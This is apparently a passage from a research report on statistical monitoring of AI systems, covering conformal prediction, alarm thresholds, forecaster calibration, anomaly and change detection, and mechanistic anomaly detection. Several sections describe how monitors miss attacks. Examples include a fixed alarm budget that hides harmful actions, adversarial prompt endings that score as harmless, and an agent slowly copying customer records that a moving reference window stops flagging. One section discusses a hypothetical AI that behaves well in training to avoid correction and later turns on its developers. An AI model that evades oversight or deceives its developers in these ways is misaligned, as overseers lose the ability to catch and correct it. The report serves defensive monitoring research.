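A single shared level has a better bound. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates the level whenever an outcome arrives, which may be up to D rounds late. In the bound, the delay multiplies only the small amount by which the level can leave the range from 0 to 1. For a delay of 1,000 rounds and the settings above, the excess is at most about 920 misses, nearly all of which could occur before the first feedback arrives. The correction could then overshoot, pushing the level so far below zero that the method gives the full range for about nine hours.

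Whether late feedback is still useful depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. This ratio explained performance well in simulations where each error resembled the one before, but less well when the data switched between regimes or when successive errors were similar only in size.

Some labels may also never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can track only a limited number of predictions until their outcomes are known. Its method chooses both the prediction sets and which predictions to track.

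### Holding the number of alarms fixed

A company without labels could adjust the threshold to keep the total alarm rate constant. This suits reviewers with limited time, but it can hide an increase in harm.

Suppose at its usual threshold the monitor flags 1% of harmless actions and 90% of harmful ones. In an ordinary hour with 999 harmless actions and one harmful one, it raises about 11 alarms. During an attack, there are 50 harmful actions and 950 harmless ones an hour. At the same threshold, the monitor would flag 45 harmful actions and about 10 harmless ones. If the company fixes the total at 11 alarms an hour, the threshold has to rise, and at least 39 of the 50 harmful actions go unflagged while the number of alarms looks normal.

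A rule that fixes the false-positive rate sets the threshold using only the scores of harmless actions. If those scores stay the same, the threshold doesn't change, and the number of alarms rises from 11 to about 55.

*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) used simulated network traffic and nearly 2,500 detectors to test a threshold that regulates total alerts. Both the true-positive and false-positive rates fell, and alerts roughly halved during the periods that contained attacks. The paper attributes the resulting drop in precision to how it merged normal and attack traffic. The detectors still raised nearly 50 alerts when the attack began, so regulating the alert rate doesn't always hide an attack.

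A monitor held at a fixed false-positive rate can still miss more harmful actions. If attackers find harmful actions that score low, those actions pass without changing the threshold or the number of alarms. If a new kind of harmless work scores high, the threshold rises to keep the false-positive rate at its target, and more harmful actions pass.

### A test on safety classifiers

In the preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studies what a company can do when labels do not arrive in time. Leong tests four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with eight to nine billion.

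Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source. The five changed sources were paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful text inside long harmless passages, public jailbreak prompts, and harmful prompts with an ending that an algorithm had optimized to fool a classifier. The detector compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with that of an initial sample and raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeded a threshold. The 800 runs covered both window lengths and used 20 random seeds.

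The detector eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and the detector raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The detector raised false alarms in 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier, and each of those streams was only 500 prompts long.

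Leong cautions that these figures measure detection of an artificial change from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, not detection of declining accuracy. The software also cut long texts short, so 200 of the 300 long passages contained no harmful text when the classifiers scored them.

After an alarm, a second component was meant to restore 90% coverage without new labels. It gave more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new prompts, as estimated by a simple statistical model. Without reweighting, coverage fell from 88–91.5% before the change to 17.5–39.5% on the paraphrased prompts. Reweighting raised it to 78.5% for DeBERTa but added at most 1.5 points for the other three.

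The method failed because each prompt was represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers, which let the statistical model separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every calibration case then received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the representation to 32 numbers raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this fix on the other changes.

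The calibration set contained only harmless prompts, whereas every prompt after the change had the label "harmful". The loss of coverage therefore reflects a change in the mix of harmless and harmful prompts as well as in their wording. A margin based only on harmless prompts provides no guarantee for harmful ones.

Ordinary variation in harmless prompts also raised the false-alarm rate, from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong ran the detector for DeBERTa on a mixture that included code and creative writing. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

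In a separate test, Leong used 22 prompts with endings that had fooled DeBERTa. The detector monitoring DeBERTa's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs because most of the attacks scored about as low as harmless prompts. A rule that fixes the false-positive rate would not have reacted to them either, since harmless prompts' scores had not changed.

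## Does a long calibrated record show that a forecaster can be trusted?

A conformal method aims at one error rate, such as one miss in ten. Many forecasters instead give each event its own probability, and a single outcome can rarely show such a forecast to be wrong. If the forecast gives rain a 30% chance, for example, it should still rain on three such days in ten. Forecasters are therefore usually judged on a long record. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

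### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast. Someone chooses which days to check, deciding on each day before its weather is known. They might check days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow a rainy day. Dawid proves that the forecaster must assign probability one to the following result: if the number of checked days grows without limit, the gap between the share of those days that are rainy and their average forecast tends to zero.

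Each day's error is the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, minus the forecast probability of rain. Given everything the forecaster knows, the expected error is zero each day and its variance is at most 1/4. After n checked days, the average error therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 days.

All these probabilities are the forecaster's own, so the theorem guarantees nothing if the forecaster's beliefs are wrong, which is why Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and gives even odds that the day will be warmer, and 80% of days turn out warmer. A coherent forecaster must attribute this to chance, because adjusting later forecasts to correct the bias would be incoherent. Dawid sees no such dilemma for a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis,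 because its users trust it only tentatively and modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. But in a published comment, Joseph Kadane asks what finite run of outcomes should count as a conflict, since no finite run constrains a limit.

Dawid left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows in one page that none can. Oakes lets the true chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance is 50 percentage points higher; otherwise, it is 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. No fixed rule for computing forecasts from past data can be calibrated under this construction. Some real forecasts, such as those of traffic, also change what they predict, so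 the construction is not purely artificial.

*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) shows that, for any forecasting system, the set of sequences on which it is calibrated is topologically rare. A topologically rare set can still have probability one, so a Bayesian can be certain that the actual sequence is in it.

### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can avoid this result by randomizing. The forecaster draws each forecast from a probability distribution, and an opponent who controls the weather may know the distribution but not the draw. Such a forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence without knowing anything about the weather.

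In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) sketch a proof that treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster may use only multiples of 1/k, and the opponent chooses a sequence of wet and dry days. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score, which is the squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, averaged over all days.

Suppose the opponent had to move first and announce a lottery over sequences. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and state the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over a long run, the expected score would be at most about 1/k. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that the forecaster can do equally well by moving first with a suitable random strategy. That single strategy keeps the expected score that low on every sequence.

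This argument shows that a strategy exists without constructing it. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains a constructive approach, introduced by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer in 2005, in which each forecast offsets past errors. The simplest version is designed only to match the total number of rainy days. It forecasts a 100% chance of rain if there have been more rainy days than forecast, and a 0% chance otherwise. After the first day, it always forecasts the previous day's weather. The number of rainy days forecast never differs from the actual number by more than one, but if wet and dry days alternate, nearly every forecast is wrong.

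Calibration requires forecasts to match observed frequencies at each forecast value separately. For any candidate value, the method adds up its past errors, giving more weight to days with similar forecasts. It looks for a value at which this sum is zero, then rounds that value at random. With a grid of five-point steps, 87% becomes 85% with probability 60% and 90% with probability 40%, so an opponent trying to make the forecasts wrong cannot know which one will be issued.

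The guarantee is weak over realistic periods. For a million forecasts in whole percentages, Perdomo and Recht's bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the number of rainy days at any one forecast value is within about 25,000 of the predicted number. If the forecaster used all the values equally often, each would occur only about 10,000 times, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

### Calibrated but uninformative

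Suppose the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, where 1 means rain. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a lower score is better.

| Forecaster | Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Sees the pattern | 0% | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| Sees the pattern but hedges | 10% | 90% | No | 0.01 |

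The constant forecaster is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The hedging forecaster is far more useful, even though it is miscalibrated because it never rains on the days with a 10% forecast. The Brier score reflects both calibration and usefulness because it equals the calibration score plus the variance of outcomes among days with the same forecast. The constant forecaster's score of 0.25 comes entirely from this variance, while the hedging forecaster's score of 0.01 comes entirely from miscalibration.

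Like a low error rate, a good Brier score can mislead when the event is rare. Suppose the monitor scores a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and those 1,000 are all the actions in a single hour. If it gives every action a 0.1% chance of harm, it is calibrated over the whole run and its Brier score is about 0.001, close to perfect. But during that hour it gives a 0.1% chance of harm to actions that are all harmful.

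Checking subgroups exposes some uninformative forecasters. If two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on odd days and on even days. It fails a check of the days that follow two dry ones, because those days are always rainy. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a random strategy can pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out, on every sequence. To pass, the forecaster has to pick up any pattern the checks would reveal. For example, if dry and rainy days alternate, calibration on odd and even days separately requires average forecasts near 0% on one and 100% on the other. However, the guarantee applies to the record only from some distant date onward, and nobody can say in advance when that date will be.

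### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that a large class of tests, not just calibration, cannot distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who knows nothing about the data. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and has at least a 95% chance of passing anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the data can then pass it with 95% probability on every sequence. The proof uses another game, in which an opponent chooses the sequence by lottery. If the opponent announced the lottery, the forecaster could state its true probabilities and pass. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a random strategy that works without the announcement. Keeping the test secret does not help if the forecaster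 knows which tests might be used and how likely each one is.

Testers can get around the theorem in several ways. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, find that a test can exclude ignorant forecasters if it uses predictions that depend on data not yet seen. For example, a tester might ask what the forecaster would have predicted if last week had been dry. People can seldom answer many such questions, but a tester can run a computer program on any invented history. But Foster and Vohra note in their survey that an ignorant forecaster may take an extremely long time to fail such a test.

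Another solution is to compare rival forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that a simple test can identify the informed one of two forecasters within a fixed time by comparing the probabilities each gave to what happened. If one forecaster states the true probabilities, then by Ville's inequality there is at most a 5% chance that the other will ever have given the observed outcomes at least 20 times as much probability. The test works only if one of them is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni also proved that when none of the rivals knows the truth, they can all produce false forecasts that pass.

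Limits on computation may also help tests expose ignorant forecasters. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a test that runs quickly but is hard to fool. The data may contain a large number followed by its factors, and the test fails anyone who did not give the correct factors a high probability. A forecaster who knows how the data arise passes easily, but an ignorant one would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

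Finally, the tester can assume that the data come from a limited class of processes. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein use a class in which forecasters can eventually learn enough to predict long-run frequencies. In their test, the forecaster must name a date by which this learning will have happened, and an ignorant forecaster cannot pass. But a finite record may not be enough to confirm the tester's assumption about the data.

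### The case for correcting past errors

Perdomo and Recht defend these methods but concede that the forecasts need not reflect any insight into the future. They argue that a forecast is good if it does well on a clearly stated measure, and that careful bookkeeping can achieve this on any data. One method can also meet several goals at once, for example by producing forecasts that are approximately calibrated and have a Brier score nearly as good as that of the best simple formula based on the available inputs.

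Some of the resulting guarantees are strong. With 100 experts, the forecaster's total squared error exceeds that of the best expert by at most (ln 100)/2, or about 2.3, however long the run. The corresponding cap for yes-or-no verdicts was about 1,517 extra errors in a million actions. If the data are i.i.d., a standard conversion turns the same algorithms into predictors whose excess error shrinks at the best possible rate, so the methods are not overly cautious on well-behaved data.

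Whether a long calibrated record shows that a forecaster can be trusted depends on how performance is measured and what the forecaster is compared with. Perdomo and Recht warn that perfectly calibrated forecasts may be useless for making decisions, and add that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

### Language models as forecasters

Forecasters built on large language models now answer questions about politics, economics and technology. A model may have read the answers to old questions during training, so the most convincing tests use questions about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark that began in 2024, compares forecasts by AI systems, the public and experts on such questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that the benchmark draws questions from the prediction platforms Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus.

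In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched its own tests, called FutureEval. FutureEval gives major models the same prompt for each question, scores their forecasts as the answers become known, and compares them with those of the platform's users and selected professionals. It also includes tournaments for specialized forecasting systems.

The results have changed quickly. In May 2025, Metaculus reported its benchmarking results under the title "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", which *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites. When FutureEval launched, the professionals were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI systems might overtake them by mid-2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. On September 5, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first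 time, and others took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These tests are stronger evidence than calibration alone because they compare rivals on the same questions. But they show only which forecaster did better, and the better forecaster's estimates may still be far from the true probabilities. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, explains that parity on ForecastBench means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. It also says recent tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

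### How many questions are enough?

Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably. A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.01, so a true gap of 0.02 equals two standard errors. The observed gap would still fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. A true gap of 0.01 would equal two standard errors only after 400 questions.

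Checking calibration takes at least as much data, because each forecast value needs its own sample. If it rains on 62 of 100 days given a 70% chance of rain, the shortfall is less than two standard deviations and may well be due to chance. These figures also hold only if the questions are independent, and ten questions about the same election may provide little more evidence than one.

A winner chosen from a large field needs an even longer record. Among 500 equally skilled entrants, an average of five will achieve a result that each has only a 1% chance of reaching. Three AI systems in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than one, but how much harder depends on how many of the hundreds of entrants were AI systems.

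Developers often replace a model within months, before the outcomes of many long-range questions are known, and the new model starts without a live record. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) instead tests systems on 287 questions about past events in nine areas and restricts their searches to material published before the forecast date. This gives a new model a record at once, but the record is trustworthy only if no later information has leaked into the search results or the model's training data.

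### Events without a precedent

A good record mainly supports trust in forecasts on questions like those in the record. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes the live benchmarks for including questions of doubtful relevance, such as professional chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) finds that one fake news article can change the forecasts of language-model systems, so a good record based on genuine news does not show that a system will be reliable when someone plants fake articles.

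The record is least informative about events that have never happened. Dawid's theorem applies only if the number of checked cases grows without limit, so it does not cover a kind of event that occurs once. Such events also barely affect average scores. Suppose two forecasters agree on 999 ordinary questions, but one gives an unprecedented disaster a 1% chance and the other gives it 30%. Over all 1,000 questions, their average Brier scores will differ by about 0.0001 if the disaster does not happen and about 0.0005 if it does. Both gaps are far too small to detect, although the two forecasts would justify very different precautions.

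Many decisions depend on what an untried action would do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to conditional ones, such as how a new law would affect crime if it passed. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts consulted for the article thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions. A live record will be slow to settle the matter, because a forecast of a law's effects cannot be scored if the law does not pass.

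## What can an anomaly detector promise when normal behaviour changes?

An anomaly detector learns only from normal cases, so it is meant to catch even unprecedented events. An AI company can therefore use one without first collecting the examples of misconduct it would need to train an ordinary probe.

### From a score to a false-positive rate

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a construction that works with almost any learning method:

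1. Collect normal cases and split them into a training set and a reference set of n cases.
2. Use the training set to fit a score that is higher for stranger cases.
3. For a new case x, compute the conformal p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

4. Flag x if p(x) is at most t, the false-positive rate that the designer will tolerate.

With 99 reference cases and t = 1%, this is the earlier rule of flagging any action that scores above all 99.

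The proof that this controls the false-positive rate uses the same ranking argument as split conformal prediction. If the new case is normal and exchangeable with the reference cases, and no two scores are equal, its rank is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 (the strangest) to n + 1. The p-value is this rank divided by n + 1, so the chance that it is at most t is no more than t. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes a false alarm less likely.

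As with split conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets. If many companies each draw 99 reference cases at random and set t = 1%, about 14% of them will have a true false-positive rate above 2%. With 9,999 cases each, about 95% will have a rate between 0.8% and 1.2%. For i.i.d. data, Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values that are valid for all but a small fraction of reference sets, where the fraction is chosen in advance. A detector that uses these p-values sometimes catches fewer anomalies.

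An unlucky reference set also affects every later verdict. An operator might test whether a batch of actions contains any anomalies by combining the actions' p-values. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at its usual setting. But Bates and colleagues show that the rate is 20.5% if the batch is three times as large as the reference set and both are large.

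None of this bounds the share of anomalies the detector catches. If the score were a random number unrelated to the case, the p-values would still be valid and the false-positive rate would still be 1%, but the detector would catch only 1% of anomalies.

### No detector works for every anomaly

A better anomaly score helps detect only some anomalies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that every detector that judges one case at a time does no better than chance against some anomalies, even if its designer knows the distribution of normal cases exactly.

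Suppose AI agents normally use 1,000 different commands equally often, and the score measures how rare a command is. All 1,000 commands then have the same score. If a compromised agent uses only one of them, such as a command that deletes a file, the detector flags its actions no more often than normal ones. The general proof extends this to any score that gives several inputs the same value. Moving probability among those inputs changes the distribution of cases but not the distribution of scores, so at every threshold the detector flags anomalous and normal cases equally often.

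The repetition might be detectable in a batch of cases, since it can't be seen in a single one.

Detectors also fail when their models estimate probabilities badly. Image models trained on photographs of clothing have assigned higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing, so a detector that flagged improbable images did worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models. They find it implausible that digits are probable under the distribution of clothing images, as some researchers concluded, because nobody would expect a digit in a collection of clothing photographs, however large it grew. Better models could correct those errors, but they would not remove the blind spots that follow from the theorem.

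Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether a detector trained only on normal cases can approach the performance of the best rule in its class as the training data grow. They require a single rate of convergence that holds for every combination of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration, and for any share of anomalies among later cases. They prove that this is impossible if every combination is allowed and the class contains at least two rules that flag different cases.

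One obstacle is overlap between normal and anomalous cases. Suppose a fraction α of actions are anomalous, half of all normal actions and every anomalous action delete a file, and the detector reads only the type of action. If it flags deletions, its error rate is (1 − α)/2. If it accepts them, its error rate is α. Flagging is better when α is above one third, but the detector cannot learn α from the training data because they contain no anomalies.

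Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. For every α, the lowest achievable error rate must equal

(1 − α) × (lowest error rate on normal cases) + α × (lowest error rate on anomalies).

Roughly, one rule must be nearly the best possible for both groups. In the example, accepting everything makes no errors on normal cases and flagging everything makes none on anomalies, but no single rule avoids errors on both.

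Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, any finite sample leaves out some normal ones, and the detector may be unable to distinguish them from anomalies. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, the detector can memorize the normal ones and flag the rest, which is as impractical as it was for Hanneke's learners. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that for detection to be learnable in one setting without overlap, the class of detectors must contain every possible rule except perhaps the one that flags everything.

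Fang and colleagues do find that detection is learnable for images when the anomalous ones clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. They advise designing different detectors for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several impossibility results become positive under non-uniform learning, where the amount of data required may vary from case to case. But a company could not then name a single number of normal examples that would be enough for every situation it might face.

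### A fixed or a moving reference set

These theorems assume that normal cases have the same distribution in use as in training. When normal behaviour changes, the company has to decide whether to update the reference set.

Suppose an AI agent reads an average of 100 customer records per task, with a standard deviation of 10 and a bell-shaped distribution. The detector scores each task by the number of records read and flags the top 1%, those above about 123. The average then starts to rise by 0.2 records a day. The company may be gaining customers, or the agent may be copying slightly more records each day for someone outside the company.

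With a fixed reference set, the detector flags 9% of tasks after 50 days, 37% after 100 days and nearly all after a year. If the cause is growth, these are false alarms, and reviewers will probably stop reading them long before the year is over.

If the reference set always consists of the last 30 days' tasks, the threshold rises with the average, and the detector flags about 2% of tasks however long the drift continues. That is a tolerable false-positive rate if growth causes the drift. But if the cause is theft, the average task reads 173 records after a year, and the detector passes 98% of tasks that it would almost certainly have flagged using the original reference set.

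In the long run, the detector flags about 1.2% of tasks with a seven-day window and about 14% with a one-year window. But no window length lets it distinguish growth from theft, because both produce the same scores.

A moving window also adapts quickly to abrupt changes. If the average jumps by 30 records overnight, the detector with the 30-day window flags 75% of tasks on the first day, about 30% on the second and about 4% a week later. The rate falls because new tasks enter the window as they arrive, and after one day they make up most of its highest scores.

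Leaving flagged tasks out of the reference set creates a different problem. Suppose the company rebuilds the set each month from the previous month's unflagged tasks, and the agent does not change. Each rebuild removes the highest scores and lowers the threshold, and after 12 rebuilds the detector flags about 12% of normal tasks. Reviewers could prevent this by putting harmless flagged tasks back. But during a slow theft, nearly all the harmful tasks are unflagged and enter the set without review.

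Another option is to keep the old reference cases but give more weight to those that resemble the new data. This approach largely failed in Leong's test of safety classifiers. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions of conformal p-values to covariate shift, which rely on such weights. Weighting cannot help with inputs unlike anything in the reference set.

A test for change in the whole stream would detect the rising average long before the end of the year, but it would not show whether growth or theft caused the rise.

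### Unusual causes instead of unusual inputs

The agent's internal processes may differ between growth and theft even if the number of records is the same. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to use such differences by flagging an output whose internal causes are unlike those that normally produce it.

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The centre, known as ARC, is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras. The proposal has three steps:

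1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal computation, of why it predicts the diamond's appearance in those cases.
3. When the model predicts the same appearance in a new case, check whether the explanation still applies.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture does not change, but the usual explanation for it, that light is reflecting from the same stable object, no longer holds. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. The model may process a strange input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

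Christiano hopes the method would also expose an AI system that behaves well in training only to avoid correction and turns against its developers later. Such a system's answers would depend on its beliefs about the world during training but on its strategy after it turned, and the method could flag this change in mechanism. The developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano concedes that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high, since even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

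Looking at causes probably does not remove the dilemma of the reference set. Suppose a robber brings a new kind of drill and the AI system guarding the vault stops it with a defence it has never used before. The diamond is safe, but the chain of causes that protected it is new. A narrow definition of the normal explanation would flag this harmless case, but a broad one might include the betrayal too, because a system that has always done whatever would increase its power is still doing so during the betrayal.

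The proposal also depends on a precise notion of explanation, which Christiano said ARC did not yet have. He thought finding explanations for the relevant behaviour might be impossible even with one.

### Experiments with quirky language models

Simpler methods can look for unusual activations without explaining them. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it named Bob. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions had to recognize Bob's behaviour on hard ones. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* gives the average AUROC in that study as 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

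To keep detectors from succeeding just by recognizing the name in the prompt, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each character. The trusted data contained four of the Alice character's names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test used 12 other names for each character and questions from the hardest quarter, so normal cases also changed between training and test.

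They tested two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the online setting, the detector had only the trusted data and judged each case as it came. The best online method averaged 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. In the offline setting, the detector could also use all the unlabelled test cases, and the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79. Offline detection can find misconduct that has already happened many times, but preventing the first serious error requires online detection.

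A detector with these average scores can still miss most anomalies when false alarms must be rare. If normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches only about 20% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.76 catches about 9%.

Results also varied widely between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, followed by the best result, for three tasks.

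| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

A company could not count on the best results, because it would need labelled anomalies to identify the best detector. Llama had learned to behave differently for Bob on all three tasks, so there was anomalous behaviour to detect on populations and sentiment, where the detectors failed. In *MAD research update 2*, EleutherAI concluded that models may develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect.

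A large shift in normal cases may explain some failures but not all. On science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard set, and the detectors for Mistral averaged 0.52. The population questions had a similar reversal, but the detectors for Mistral averaged 0.91 on them.

The most mechanistic methods estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of them consistently beat methods that used activations alone. Combining several detectors may not help much either. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the results of activation-based detectors, which suggests that they miss the same anomalies. The mechanistic scores were more independent, but simply adding them to the activations did not improve detection.

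Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests. EleutherAI has made this work a lower priority until it finds a substantially new approach.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still working on the earlier problem of explaining neural networks' behaviour, and describes its current research as producing formal mechanistic explanations. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the present goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on sampled inputs would. Sampling is a weak standard for rare events, since a harmful output that occurs once in a billion runs will probably not appear in a million samples.

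## How quickly can a change in the data be detected?

An anomaly detector judges one case at a time, so it misses changes that affect only how often ordinary cases occur. A change detector can detect these because it accumulates evidence over many cases. A company could keep a predictor whose guarantee assumes stable data and run a change detector beside it to raise an alarm when that assumption fails. How much this helps depends on how many errors the predictor makes before the alarm.

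### CUSUM and the detection delay

The standard method is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose the monitor's normal error rate is 1%, reviewers establish the true verdict on a random sample of its actions, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. CUSUM keeps a score that starts at zero:

1. After an error, add ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.693.
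2. After a correct verdict, add ln(0.98/0.99), or about −0.010.
3. If the score is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

Each addition is the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at a 2% error rate than at 1%. At 1% the score tends to fall, and the reset keeps it near zero. At 2% it rises by an average of

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.010 ≈ 0.0039

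per case. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It measures how much evidence of the change one case provides.

Chance alone will eventually push the score over any threshold. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe the two usual measures of a detector's performance, which are the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes and the average delay after a real change. A threshold of h = ln A ensures that the average time to a false alarm is at least A cases. After the change, the score has to climb by about ln A, so

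delay ≈ ln A / (Kullback–Leibler divergence).

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than this in the limit of large A.

The table applies the formula to A = 100,000, with a CUSUM tuned to each new error rate. The monitor checks 1,000 actions an hour, and reviewers label ten of them.

| New error rate | Labelled cases before the alarm | Time | Extra errors by then |
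|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 2,900 | 12 days | about 2,900 |
| 5% | about 280 | 28 hours | about 1,100 |
| 10% | about 80 | 8 hours | about 720 |

These thresholds are cautious. In the first row, the true average time to a false alarm is tens of millions of cases. If a company used simulation to find the threshold that makes this average exactly 100,000 cases, it could reduce the delays for 2% and 10% to about 1,200 and 55 cases.

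Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of A. Raising A tenfold adds only 20%. The size of the change and the company's guess about that size affect the delay far more. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 2% takes about 190 cases to detect a rise to 10%, while one designed for 10% takes about 80. But the CUSUM designed for 10% is nearly useless for detecting a rise to 2%, because its score still tends to fall after such a small change.

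In the hour when the monitor makes 1,000 straight errors, reviewers would see an error every six minutes. A CUSUM designed to detect a 10% error rate would raise the alarm after five reviewed errors, when the monitor had already made about 500. One designed to detect a 2% error rate would need 17 reviewed errors, more than reviewers would see in that hour.

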